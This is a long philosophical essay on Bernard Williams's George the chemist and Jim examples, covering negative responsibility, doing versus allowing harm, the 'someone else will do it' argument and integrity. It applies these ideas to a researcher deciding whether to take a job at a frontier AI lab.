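# Integrity, negative responsibility and Williams's George the chemist, applied to AI work

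## What is George's choice, and why did Williams invent it?

George the chemist is a character in a thought experiment by the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003). The story appeared in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, in one half of the book, and Williams attacks it in the other. George's story takes up only one paragraph, but philosophers still return to it when they discuss personal integrity, morally doubtful jobs and the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway.

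George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is finding it extremely hard to get a job. His health is not robust, which limits the jobs he can take. His wife has to work to support the family, and they have severe problems finding care for their small children. This causes a great deal of strain, especially for the children. An older chemist who knows all this offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he doesn't much like them either, but that the job and the laboratory will still be there whatever George decides. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He admits in confidence that he is alarmed by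 the other man's zeal, and that concern for George's family is only part of his motive. George is deeply attached to his wife, who sees nothing particularly wrong with this kind of research. Williams asks what George should do.

Almost every detail makes refusal harder to justify. George has children, so refusing would harm other people as well as him. His wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work, so he cannot decline for her sake. The older chemist is certain that a more zealous rival would take the job, so on the facts as given George would speed up the weapons research by refusing. That leaves little reason to refuse except George's own opposition to the work.

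Williams paired George with Jim, who wanders into the central square of a small South American town during a botanical expedition. Soldiers have tied twenty Indigenous people against a wall. The captain questions Jim, satisfies himself that he is there by accident, and explains that after recent protests against the government, his men are about to kill these twenty, a random group of inhabitants, to deter further protests. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the guest's privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill them all. Jim wonders whether he could get hold of a gun and threaten the soldiers, but any such attempt would clearly end with all the captives dead, and Jim too. The captives and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to accept.

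### Why a utilitarian accepts both offers

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, whoever produces them. It doesn't specify which consequences are good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* gives the deliberately absurd example of a consequentialist who thinks everyone ought to cause as much suffering as possible. Utilitarianism is the kind of consequentialism that measures consequences by total well-being. Smart's version counts the welfare of all human beings, or perhaps of all sentient beings, and he applied the test to each act separately. He thought it irrational to keep a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good, and called the habit "rule worship". George therefore cannot satisfy Smart by pointing to a rule such as "never work on weapons", even if the world would be better off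 if everyone followed it.

A person who rejects consequentialism denies less than people often think. Williams imagines someone who knows that if he keeps his promise, several other people will break theirs. He may agree that a world with more kept promises is better and still think he ought to keep his own, because making other people keep theirs may not be his business. A consequentialist has to reject that combination, since for a consequentialist the right act is always the one that leads to the best state of affairs the agent can bring about. The man who keeps his promise can still allow that he ought to break it in a sufficiently awful case.

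Jim's sum is short. One person dies or twenty do, and the one whom Jim shoots would have died in any case.

A utilitarian would compare what happens if George accepts the job with what happens if he refuses. The laboratory carries on and somebody fills the post either way, so those facts don't affect the comparison. His decision does affect the family's income, the strain on his wife, the care of the children and the speed of the research. If George accepts, the first three improve, and the research moves more slowly than it would under the rival, which is a benefit if one assumes, as George and the older chemist both seem to, that progress in chemical and biological weapons is bad. A utilitarian can weigh George's unhappiness at doing work he abhors against these benefits, but unless that unhappiness is very great, accepting is the better choice. The utilitarian gives no further weight to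 the fact that George, who opposes the weapons, would be the one developing them. If he refuses, consequentialists would also hold him responsible for the rival's extra progress, since they hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about, a doctrine that Williams named negative responsibility.

A utilitarian who dislikes these answers might look for other consequences that would change them. Williams considered two. One is the effect on the agent. Suppose George takes the job and is wretched because he believes he has done wrong. By utilitarian standards he has done right, so his guilt rests on a mistake, and a consistent utilitarian should discourage such feelings instead of letting them decide the matter. Williams went on to argue that a strict utilitarian should give them no weight at all. He imagined a society in which most people, out of prejudice,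 cannot bear the presence of a small and harmless minority. If their discomfort counts merely because they feel it, a utilitarian calculation could well favour removing the minority. To avoid that result, the utilitarian has to ignore any distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards, and George's guilt is distress of this sort.

The other candidate is precedent, since George's example might lead other people to do what they shouldn't. Williams granted that precedents have real effects in some cases, but George holds no public position, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about weapons work.

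The argument about guilt works better for Jim than for George. Jim's bad feelings could not outweigh nineteen lives, but George's feelings, as Williams conceded, make up a larger part of what is at stake. A father who comes home every evening hating himself may harm his children more than a shortage of money did, and that harm would be real even if a utilitarian thinks the self-hatred confused. So the utilitarian case for accepting the job depends on quantities that the story doesn't give. Williams allowed for this by claiming only that utilitarians would find the answers obvious if the situations were essentially as he described them, with no further special factors.

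### What Williams thought George and Jim should do

Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George but probably right about Jim. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, notes this difference and says that Williams's complaint in Jim's case was that utilitarianism makes the answer too obvious, and so cannot explain why the case is troubling or why Jim ought to feel torn.

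Williams told both stories mainly to make that complaint, not only to collect readers' reactions and count them against utilitarianism. The first thing to ask, he wrote, is "do you really accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question?" He thought utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He tied this idea to integrity, by which he meant the unity between a person, their deepest commitments and their actions, rather than honesty. That special responsibility is nearly the whole case for George refusing, so anyone who leaves it out will get the answer wrong. Jim might give it full weight and still shoot, whereas a utilitarian in his place would shoot without noticing that there was anything of the kind to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* traces the same worry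 through much of his work, which it presents as a long attempt to work out how moral theory can avoid estranging people from their deepest values and projects.

Williams said little about why George and Jim should get different verdicts, when both can prevent something worse by doing what they find abhorrent. He asked how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed. If it mostly is, Jim's reason for not shooting is weak, because refusing would leave more people dead. He also asked how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present for Jim, while the victims of George's research would be hypothetical, future or somewhere else. He noted that the gap between the two outcomes is smaller for George, but declined to take the discussion further. He wrote only that, once one looks at George's case in terms of a person's own projects and convictions,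 it is "not hard to see" that the utilitarian solution is wrong. Someone who does not already look at it that way will find this unconvincing, and the verdict on George depends on the strength of Williams's argument about integrity.

Williams also acknowledged that his stories are artificial. He warned that examples in moral philosophy often limit the alternative courses of action arbitrarily, and he thought this objection might apply particularly to George. The older chemist has influence, so perhaps he could use it for a third candidate who is neither a zealot nor a conscientious objector. George might find work outside research, or take the job and then tell the public what the laboratory is doing. The difficulty with Jim's story is more that it begins in the middle, which cuts off questions about how he came to be there and what he might owe to anyone as a result. Williams replied that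 readers who find the examples crippled by these limits should rework them in a richer form. He had less patience with readers who reject every imagined case, because when we think about an actual decision, we constantly ask how things would look if the circumstances were a little different.

This seems a fair defence of inventing George, but it does not justify applying the verdict directly to an actual job offer, where there are usually more than two options and nobody can be certain who the next candidate is.

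### "Someone else will do it"

The older chemist tells George that if he refuses the work, someone else will do it. This is the replacement claim, a claim of fact that can be true, false or only likely. The older chemist also invites George to conclude from it that he may, or even should, take the job. The inference from the claim to that conclusion is the replacement argument. George can accept the claim but reject the argument and turn the job down.

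A consequentialist subtracts what George's replacement would do from what George would do. MacAskill, who defends a version of this reasoning, describes a charity worker called Sophie who saves ten lives a week in a post where her replacement would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm: if George's research would bring a weapon forward by one year and his rival's would bring it forward by three, George delays the weapon by two years by taking the job. Williams made the rival more diligent than George so that, by this reasoning, refusing the job does harm rather than merely achieving nothing. MacAskill does not think the subtraction settles everything, though. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that George's commitments give him a strong ethical reason to refuse, but argues that many people who take controversial jobs are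 not in George's position.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is a partial retreat by the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded. It criticises people who reason that the direct harm they would do in a job doesn't matter because somebody else would take the job instead. It argues that the existence of a replacement shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than it appears, not that it is zero. The organisation's later guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), also questions whether the same work would get done anyway. An employer who offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit adds to the work that gets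 done. George's case is the opposite on the first point, since the older chemist wants him because he would push the research less hard. The guide separately argues that even if the work would get done either way, there is a strong common-sense moral case for not doing it yourself.

An AI researcher can face a version of George's choice today. Suppose she fears that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and a frontier lab offers her a job. (A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.) She might work on capabilities, making models more powerful, or on safety, making them safer or better understood. The capabilities job is closer to George's, since nobody in Williams's story offers him work on protecting people from the weapons. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) describes a real decision of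 this kind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its model, Claude. He wrote that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. The older chemist makes the same point to George about a single job. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite side. It describes helping with frontier capabilities research as, by strong default, one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. It is only slightly less critical of safety jobs, arguing that most safety work at the labs enables or excuses the building of still more powerful models.

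## Are we as responsible for what we let others do as for what we do?

A consequentialist who tells George to take the job counts the rival's research as a consequence of George's refusal. Someone who tells an AI researcher to join a frontier lab because a more reckless person would otherwise get the post reasons the same way. Both rely on the doctrine of negative responsibility, which Williams argued consequentialists cannot avoid.

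### Why consequentialists have to accept it

For a consequentialist, value lies ultimately in states of affairs, that is, in how the world turns out. If the world in which George accepts the job and the world in which he refuses it contain the same weapons, deaths and happiness, neither is better, whoever did what. The way an outcome comes about can affect its value. If Pedro enjoys shooting people, for example, his pleasure is part of the outcome. But once everything of that kind is included, Williams argues (in Smart and Williams), it can make no further difference to a consequentialist who produced the result. So, on this view, if George is responsible for anything, he must be just as responsible for what he lets happen as for what he does.

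Williams allowed that a consequentialist can attach value to actions as well as to happiness, and so count a killing as worse than an accidental death. But this doesn't solve her problem, because twenty killings by Pedro would still be worse than one by Jim. As long as there is a single ranking of outcomes for everybody, she cannot tell Jim to give a killing extra weight because he would be the killer.

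Williams used "responsible" here in a modest sense, meaning that a person has to take these outcomes into account when deciding what to do. A utilitarian who holds Jim responsible for twenty deaths in this sense need not think that the villagers should punish him.

Williams also connected the doctrine with a principle of impartiality that most moral outlooks, not only consequentialism, include in some form. On this principle, "it's me" is never in itself a moral reason, so a gas attack that kills George is morally no worse than one that kills a stranger. Consequentialists, he argued, extend the principle from the people who receive benefits and harms to the people who produce them, so that it makes no moral difference in itself whether George or his rival invents the gas. He thought this explained why some people find consequentialism more serious than its alternatives, and he considered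 that high-mindedness part of what is wrong with it. The extension needs its own argument, because someone can consistently believe both that George's life matters no more than a stranger's and that George is specially responsible for what he does himself.

Williams's general statement of the doctrine is that an agent who knows that doing X will lead to outcome O1, and that refraining will lead to a worse outcome, O2, is responsible for O2 if he voluntarily refrains. For Jim, X is shooting one captive, O1 is one death and O2 is twenty. Williams agreed that if Jim refuses, the relatives of the other nineteen can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented their deaths. For George, X is taking the job, O1 is slower research and a better life for his family, and O2 is faster research and continued strain at home. The requirement that the agent know the outcomes matters a lot, because George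 has only the older chemist's word for what his rival would do. Williams set aside the question of how much effort a utilitarian must put into finding out what she could prevent.

### Two ways for twenty people to die

The doctrine looks stranger if one changes Jim's story slightly. Suppose Pedro is not there, the captain makes Jim choose between shooting one captive and shooting all twenty, and Jim shoots all twenty. In the original story, if Jim refuses to shoot anyone, Pedro shoots all twenty. Either way, twenty people die when only one had to, so a utilitarian has to rate the two choices as equally bad, apart from side effects such as how Jim and Pedro feel afterwards. Few people would agree, because the Jim who shoots twenty people when he could have shot one is a mass murderer, while the Jim who refuses may have made a terrible mistake but has not murdered anyone.

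A utilitarian can reply that this reaction confuses how bad an act was with how harshly we should condemn the person who did it. Smart distinguished the two. He thought that praising and blaming people are themselves acts, which we should judge by their effects. There could be good reason to condemn the Jim who shoots twenty people much more fiercely than the Jim who lets Pedro shoot them, because people like the first are dangerous and people who can't bring themselves to shoot mostly aren't. This explains much of the reaction. Williams objected that blame works partly because people who are blamed ask whether they deserve it, so it would lose some of its effect if everyone knew that only its usefulness mattered. The reply also does little to help Jim before he acts, when he wants to know whether killing twenty people himself would be any worse than letting Pedro do it.

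### Foot and Rachels on doing and allowing harm

An obvious explanation of the difference is that one Jim kills twenty people and the other allows Pedro to kill them. The British philosopher Philippa Foot made an influential case for this distinction six years before Williams published the George example. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she wrote that most of us allow people in poor countries to starve, and that there is surely something wrong with us that we do. Yet nobody thinks this is the same as sending them poisoned food. Foot explained the difference by distinguishing duties not to injure people (negative duties) from duties to help them (positive duties). Negative duties are generally stricter. We may not commit murder to get food for our starving children, even though feeding them is about as strict as a positive duty can be.

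Some of Foot's examples anticipate Jim's predicament. A tyrant threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. A mad murderer, known to keep his promises, will kill two people unless we kill an innocent citizen. If allowing harm were as bad as doing it, anyone who wanted us to do something wrong would only have to threaten to do something worse. Foot concluded that we may refuse to give in to "the threats of bad men".

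This seems to mean that Jim may refuse, but another of her examples supports shooting the captive. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him, and his companions have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with everyone else if they do nothing. Foot thought it reasonable to use the dynamite in that version, since he will die anyway and the others need not. The captive Jim would shoot is in the same position, whereas the innocent citizen in the mad murderer example would presumably be safe if we refused. So someone who accepts Foot's distinction can still believe that Jim should shoot. Foot herself said she was not arguing that we may never injure one person to help others.

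In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, the philosopher James Rachels (1975) argued that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He was challenging the medical rule that a doctor may sometimes let a patient die but may never give a lethal injection, and he did so by comparing two cases. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the boy and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but when he sneaks in he finds that the boy has slipped, hit his head and fallen face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels argued that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that "I only let him die" would be a grotesque defence. He thought killing seems worse because most of the killings we hear about are murders from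 terrible motives, while most of the cases of letting die we hear about involve humane doctors.

If Rachels is right, a lot of ordinary morality has to change. 3:16 AM's *on doing and allowing harm* points out that we excuse people for not helping when helping would seriously damage their own lives, but we don't accept the same excuse for doing harm. Without the distinction between doing and allowing harm, we would have to accept the excuse in both cases, which makes morality much more permissive, or in neither, which makes it much more demanding.

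Most readers agree with Rachels about Jones, but his general conclusion is harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects several replies. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, objected that Rachels assumes a factor that matters in one pair of cases must matter in every pair, as if each factor added a fixed amount to a total. Warren Quinn argued that the distinction is about how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter someone's home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, it may take far more to justify killing someone than to justify letting him die, even if Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally wicked. Quinn's reply is more useful here because Jim and George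 do have a justification to offer and need to know whether it is good enough.

### Why Williams turned to projects instead

Williams did not rest his case on the distinction between action and inaction. He thought it mattered greatly in morality and that hardly any moral outlook could do without it. But he also found it unclear, in ways that make it fail in very difficult cases, just when we need to rely on it. Later debates about people who remove a barrier to harm support him on this. If a man jumps from a burning building and his enemy takes away the firefighters' net, the enemy seems to have killed him. If a doctor unplugs one patient's respirator to save five others, the doctor seems more to have let the patient die. Both removed a barrier, and philosophers still disagree about whether such cases count as doing harm, allowing it or something else. Williams also thought that Jim could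 hardly say that twenty deaths in front of him were none of his business.

He relied instead on the difference between my projects and someone else's. A project, in his usage, can be almost anything a person pursues, from getting enough to eat to abolishing chemical weapons. If Jim refuses and Pedro kills the captives, the killing is an outcome of the refusal in the weak sense that it would not have happened if Jim had accepted. But Jim has not made it happen, because he has not made Pedro shoot. Williams remarked that if the captain told Jim that his refusal left the captain no alternative, the captain would be lying. Jim's refusal gives the soldiers an opportunity to carry out their own intentions.

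Williams therefore proposed looking at the effect of Pedro's projects on Jim's decision, instead of the supposed effect of Jim's decision on the world through Pedro. For a utilitarian, other people's projects largely determine what one ought to do. One should help with them if they are harmless and frustrate them if they are harmful. In George's case, this has the odd result that the keener his rival is on chemical weapons, the stronger the utilitarian argument for George to work on them himself. Williams's argument about integrity develops the complaint that making George's decisions depend on other people in this way would alienate him from his own convictions.

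Jonathan Bennett's *Two Departures from Consequentialism* (1989) suggests a difficulty for anyone who puts much weight on the other person's choice. It compares the idea that I ought not to kill an innocent person to stop someone else from killing several with the idea that I ought not to kill one to save several from an accident. Bennett thought that even moralists who see a difference between these would agree that what they share is more important. Suppose a landslide is about to kill the twenty captives and Jim can stop it only by shooting one of them. If he is nearly as reluctant to shoot as before, Pedro's wicked intentions cannot be the main source of his reluctance. Williams's distinction still holds, since the shooting would be Jim's own act and the landslide would not, but the case does suggest that "my projects" matters more to the distinction than "someone else's".

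### Harris and Davis in defence of negative responsibility

John Harris replied to Williams in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity* (Harris 1974), and Nancy Davis criticised him in 1980. *Preliminary objection to Williams*, an online discussion of the argument, credits them both with the objection that Williams was wrong to blame negative responsibility for what is wrong with utilitarianism. We naturally try to stop an evil agent. A man who watches a murder through his window and does not phone the police cannot excuse himself by saying that the murder was somebody else's project. Harris went further in *Violence and Responsibility* (Harris 1980), arguing that we are all responsible for the harm we could have prevented and attacking the view that killing is morally different from letting die.

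This objection is not fatal to Williams, because he did not claim that Jim has no responsibility for what Pedro does. He accepted that Jim could have prevented the deaths and thought that he should probably shoot. He rejected the claim that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. Foot shows how to condemn the man at the window without accepting that claim. She called the duty to prevent other people from inflicting injury "a very strict duty indeed", although less strict than the duty not to inflict it oneself. *Preliminary objection to Williams* instead reads Williams as objecting only to the way in which utilitarians demand negative responsibility. On this reading, he does not object to someone trying to stop a murderer because she hates murder, but he does object to a theory on which she should stop the murderer because of an impartial calculation, and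 should help him if the calculation came out differently.

Samuel Scheffler, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues directly for a special responsibility for what one does. He points out that anyone who holds herself to a moral requirement has to regulate her own conduct. Regulating one's conduct is something one does, so she already treats what she does as specially her concern. He concludes that people who hold one another responsible need some distinction between doing and allowing, even if philosophers can't agree on how to draw it. Harris could accept that we control our own conduct in a way that we don't control other people's, and still ask why failing to save someone is not simply a bad way of conducting oneself. Scheffler's argument needs a further step to answer this, and he tries to supply it by arguing that treating people only as instruments for producing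 the best outcome is incompatible with holding them responsible at all.

White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, connects negative responsibility with the common complaint that utilitarianism asks too much. People who make this complaint usually have sacrifices in mind, such as giving a kidney to a stranger or staying in a hateful job to earn money for charity. White thinks these sacrifices are beside the point, because obeying the rules against murder and theft can also require great sacrifice, and nobody takes that as an objection to the rules. He argues that if utilitarianism does ask too much, it is because it holds us responsible for too much. George's case fits this diagnosis unusually well. He and his family would be better off if he took the job, so a utilitarian who tells him to take it is asking for very little sacrifice. If she is still asking too much, it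 must be because she holds him responsible for how zealously another chemist would do the work.

*Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility* also reads Williams's objection as being about responsibility. It argues that a moral theory may call something right or wrong only if agents could reasonably be responsible for it, and that consequentialists can accept this limit too. The dispute would then shift from whether George should care about consequences to which ones he is responsible for.

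### George's refusal and his rival's choice

If George accepts the job, he does weapons research, whereas if he refuses, he allows his rival to do it. The older chemist points out that the work will go ahead anyway, but Frances Howard-Snyder's examples suggest that this does not undermine the contrast. In one, an SS officer named Franz tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way and at the same time. Franz made no difference to whether the victim died, yet he plainly killed him, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in does not diminish Franz's wrongdoing at all. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, likewise thinks that philosophers have made the distinction harder to analyse by assuming that someone who does harm must make the difference to whether it occurs.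 So even if the rival would do the research in George's place, George would still be doing it if he took the job, not merely allowing it.

Unlike Franz, George would probably do less harm than his replacement. A closer parallel would be a Franz who takes Hans's shift so that the prisoner will suffer less. He is still a torturer, but he now has a defence, and its strength depends on how much suffering he prevents and how sure he can be of preventing it. Jim can count on saving nineteen lives, while George would have to guess how much sooner his more zealous rival would produce a weapon and whether anyone would use it. If doing harm takes more justification than allowing it, Jim has a much stronger justification than George.

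Refusing the job is allowing in Foot's plainest sense, which she called forbearing to prevent, because the research is already going on and George declines to step in. Resigning after a year would be harder to classify, because George would be removing the obstacle that had kept his rival out. On Jeff McMahan's account, this would probably still count as allowing. He argues that withdrawing a protection allows harm if the person withdrawing it also provided it and it needed more from them to continue. George's slowness protects people only while he stays in the job and keeps working slowly. On the same account, a careful researcher who leaves a frontier lab, and so makes room for a careless one, allows the careless researcher's work rather than doing it.

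If George refuses, the faster research also depends on his rival freely choosing to take the post and work hard at it, and George does nothing to make him. But if George accepts, any poisoning likewise depends on governments and soldiers freely choosing to use what he helped to make. If the rival's freedom relieves George of responsibility for the rival's discoveries, it is hard to see why the soldiers' freedom would not relieve him of responsibility for the deaths. He would then lose one of his best reasons for refusing.

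George could answer that he objects to developing the weapons, whoever uses them. He would be doing that work himself every day, and that doesn't depend on any later decision by a general. Whether the work would also make him complicit in the general's decision is a separate question. On this answer, defending his refusal depends less on which deaths he would cause or prevent, and more on explaining why he should mind so much about doing the research himself when a worse man will otherwise do more of it.

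## What does Williams mean by integrity, and does his argument work?

To justify refusing, George needs a reason to mind so much about doing the research himself. Williams's answer was that a utilitarian who tells George to take the job is attacking his integrity. Williams used "integrity" to mean acting from one's own commitments, so George could do the job honestly, turn down every bribe and still act against his integrity.

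The argument starts from people's projects, which in Smart and Williams include matters of taste, creative work and projects that come from a general hatred of cruelty or killing. Williams called a project a commitment when a person is so deeply involved in it that it is part of what their life is about. People can have commitments to another person, an institution, a career, their own genius or the pursuit of danger. A commitment may be what only one stretch of a life is about. It also differs from a very strong desire. A starving man wants food more than anything else, but so would anybody in his place, whereas a man who has spent thirty years restoring steam engines would be a rather different person if he had never cared about them.

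### From projects to alienation

Williams's argument has roughly five steps:

1. A utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible. People get much of their well-being from pursuing other things, so if nobody wanted anything except to maximise well-being, there would be very little to maximise.
2. Some of these other things are commitments. A utilitarian has no reason to discourage commitments in general, since people who have them may well be happier than people who don't.
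3. When she decides what to do, a utilitarian has to treat her own commitments as one source of satisfaction among everybody's, and set them aside whenever the total would be higher without them.
4. That total depends on what other people want and what they are about to do. Other people's projects, including wicked ones, can therefore settle what she does.
5. Someone who decides in this way becomes a channel through which everybody's projects turn into the best overall result. Her actions no longer come from her own convictions, so she is alienated from them, and Williams called this an "attack on [her] integrity" in the most literal sense.

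A utilitarian might refuse to count moral commitments as sources of happiness. George's opposition to chemical weapons is already a concern for other people's welfare, she might say, so counting his satisfaction as well would be a kind of double counting. Williams replied that this would rule out every desire that isn't plainly selfish. It would leave people with only selfish wants and a general benevolence towards everybody, without the attachments to friends, causes and work that most people have.

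The claim that commitments make people happier is less certain. Marriages break up, causes fail, and some people would have had easier lives if they had cared less. Williams offered the claim only as something a utilitarian might discover, for instance by finding that people with commitments have fewer breakdowns. He also suspected that a commitment can make sense of a person's life without making them happy. But his argument needs only the weaker point that many people have commitments and that a utilitarian has no general objection to them.

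Williams's argument depends on the step from counting a commitment to being alienated from it. A utilitarian will say that she has already counted George's commitment, because she included the satisfaction he would get from refusing and found that it was outweighed. Williams thought this a perfectly reasonable answer about most projects. If George has to give up an afternoon's fishing to drive a neighbour to hospital, he has no complaint. But Williams denied that this answer is enough by itself when the project is a commitment.

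Williams thought that once George is prepared to see his opposition to chemical weapons as a quantity of satisfaction, which he could trade for enough satisfaction of other kinds, he no longer holds it as a conviction. That conviction is about chemical weapons, not about how George will feel. So Williams's objection isn't that the utilitarian underestimated how much George would suffer.

Williams also said that George's wife has some reason to care about her husband's integrity, whereas the captives, quite properly, have no interest in Jim's. He doubted that a utilitarian could describe this difference. A utilitarian can say that George's wife will have to live with him if he becomes miserable, but a wife may also want her husband not to become someone who gave up what he believed in, even if he would be cheerful about it.

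### Five readings of the argument

Philosophers disagree about what the argument is meant to prove. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, took George and Jim to be counterexamples, meant to show that utilitarianism is false because it gives the wrong answer in these cases. On this reading the argument is weak, because anyone who thinks that George should accept the job can simply say so. The reading also fits poorly with Williams's concession that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. In 1995 Williams wrote that he had not been trying to disprove a theory by counterexample.

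Elizabeth Ashford reads Williams as complaining that utilitarians demand too much, because they ask people to set aside commitments that are part of their identity. If the complaint succeeded, it would show a limit to what morality can require. Ashford thinks it fails because any plausible morality requires people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, and while so many people live in extreme poverty, the world is in something like a permanent emergency. George is in any case an odd example of excessive demands, since he has to give up only the commitment itself.

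On a more psychological reading, Williams argued that people who fully accept utilitarianism can't have commitments. They have to regard their own projects as dispensable and no more important than anyone else's, and nobody can regard a commitment in that way. Someone with a commitment might still give it up in an extreme case. If a terrorist threatened to kill a million people unless George spent one day in the laboratory, George would be a fanatic to refuse, and having a commitment can't require fanaticism. But someone with a commitment doesn't ordinarily treat abandoning it as an option. When George looks for work, he compares salaries, hours and journeys, and doesn't consider weapons laboratories. The older chemist forces him to reopen a question he had thought closed, but for a utilitarian it was never closed, because a large enough benefit could always have changed the answer.

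This seems to me the most faithful of the readings that make the argument an attack on utilitarians in particular, but it would not prove that utilitarianism is false. A utilitarian can agree that she has no commitments in Williams's sense and say that people are better off without them, since a person who won't consider giving something up for others' sake is not obviously admirable. To show that her position is incoherent, Williams would also need to show that utilitarians ought to have commitments. He might argue that commitments make people happy, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have them. Her duty is to maximise everybody's happiness, and she might do this best by giving up something that would have made her own life go better. She may also say that she doesn't need to think about total happiness whenever she acts, which is the basis of Peter Railton's reply to Williams.

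Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, complained that Williams left it obscure which feature of utilitarianism threatens integrity, and proposed an answer. People care about their projects from their own point of view, usually far more than the projects' impersonal value would justify, but a utilitarian has to give each project time and energy in strict proportion to that value. She may argue that people usually do the most good by looking after their own affairs, since, as the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick pointed out, they know their own needs best. But the mismatch remains, because she still has to stop whenever stopping would do more good overall.

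On this reading, it doesn't matter whether a zealous rival or an earthquake has turned the total against George's project. The objection also applies to every consequentialist, whatever she thinks makes an outcome good, since all consequentialists require people to produce the best outcome available. It supports a permission to give one's own projects extra weight, which Scheffler calls an agent-centred prerogative. George would then be free to refuse the job but equally free to accept it, so a reader who feels that he ought to refuse will need a further argument.

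Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, argues that a permission misses the point. On this view, the objection is to how utilitarians expect people to think, not to what they tell people to do or how much they ask people to give up. A diner choosing between pork schnitzel and spaghetti carbonara can trade one pleasure for the other. A vegetarian on principle can't treat the pork as one more attraction, and if he drops the principle because the schnitzel looks good, he wasn't committed to it. Commitments can still lose, particularly to other commitments. In Greek legend, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if he had no better option, his duty to his daughter was real, and he is right to be in agony over failing in it.

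Marshall supports this reading with another of Williams's examples. A man can save either his wife or a stranger, and saves his wife. If he has to tell himself that she is his wife and that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, he has had, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". An impartial morality may approve of the rescue, so the man doesn't need further permission. He objects to having to consider his wife impartially before he may act.

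Marshall's account explains very well why Williams could allow Jim to shoot and still complain about utilitarians, since Jim may reach the utilitarian's answer without finding it obvious. Two parts of the account are less convincing. Marshall limits commitments to ethical judgements about other people or things beyond oneself, but Williams's own list included one's own genius and the pursuit of danger. Marshall also makes integrity a very modest property, which people have as long as they make decisions from reasonably lasting motives of their own. Only people whose motives are so unstable that we might doubt whether they are agents would lack it. It is then hard to see how George would lose anything by taking the job, since he would still have lasting motives, including feeding his children. Probably the most Marshall can say is that the utilitarian attacks George's integrity by telling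 him to deliberate as if he were someone else, whether or not George manages to do it.

### Does everyone's integrity count?

Whichever reading one prefers, Williams has to explain why other moral outlooks don't have the same fault. Scheffler points out that almost any morality, apart from complete egoism, requires people to give up their projects when the circumstances are bad enough. If integrity protected every commitment against every moral demand, there would be no morality left. Even a man who has devoted his life to avenging his brother must not commit murder, however deeply he identifies with revenge.

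Williams can answer that he never claimed so much, and that it matters how a moral demand arises. The avenger knows in advance that murder is forbidden. If George follows the utilitarian, he may keep his commitment on Monday, when the next candidate is lazy, but must drop it on Tuesday, when a zealot applies. This looks like a difference, but it proves less than Williams wanted. If I am on my way to my wedding and see someone push a child into a river, I ought to stop and help. Someone else's action has changed what I ought to do, but few people would think that a threat to my integrity. So the objection must be that utilitarianism sets no limit on how often other people's conduct may settle what I should do, or on how small the gain may be, rather than that this happens at all. Scheffler's strict proportion captures this better than Williams's emphasis on other people's projects.

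A utilitarian can also make utilitarianism itself her commitment. Suppose a chemist cares about the general happiness as deeply as George hates chemical weapons, and takes the job to keep out a more zealous chemist. She acts from her deepest conviction, so she isn't alienated from her action. Williams allowed that maximising good outcomes is a project, but argued that it would be empty if nobody had any other projects. That shows only that not everyone could live this way, since one person could do so as long as other people had other projects.

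Williams's remaining objection concerns people who aren't committed utilitarians. Utilitarians think that they too ought to take the job in George's position, but George could do so wholeheartedly only by becoming a different sort of person. A utilitarian may reply that moral improvement often requires this. A slave-owner who comes to see that slavery is wrong has to give up a way of life with which he identified, and nobody should want to protect him from that. So George's having to change doesn't show that the utilitarian is mistaken. But the utilitarian can't show that George is mistaken by calling him squeamish, either. As Marshall notes, she is then inviting him to look at his feelings as a utilitarian would, and he has no reason to accept if he isn't one.

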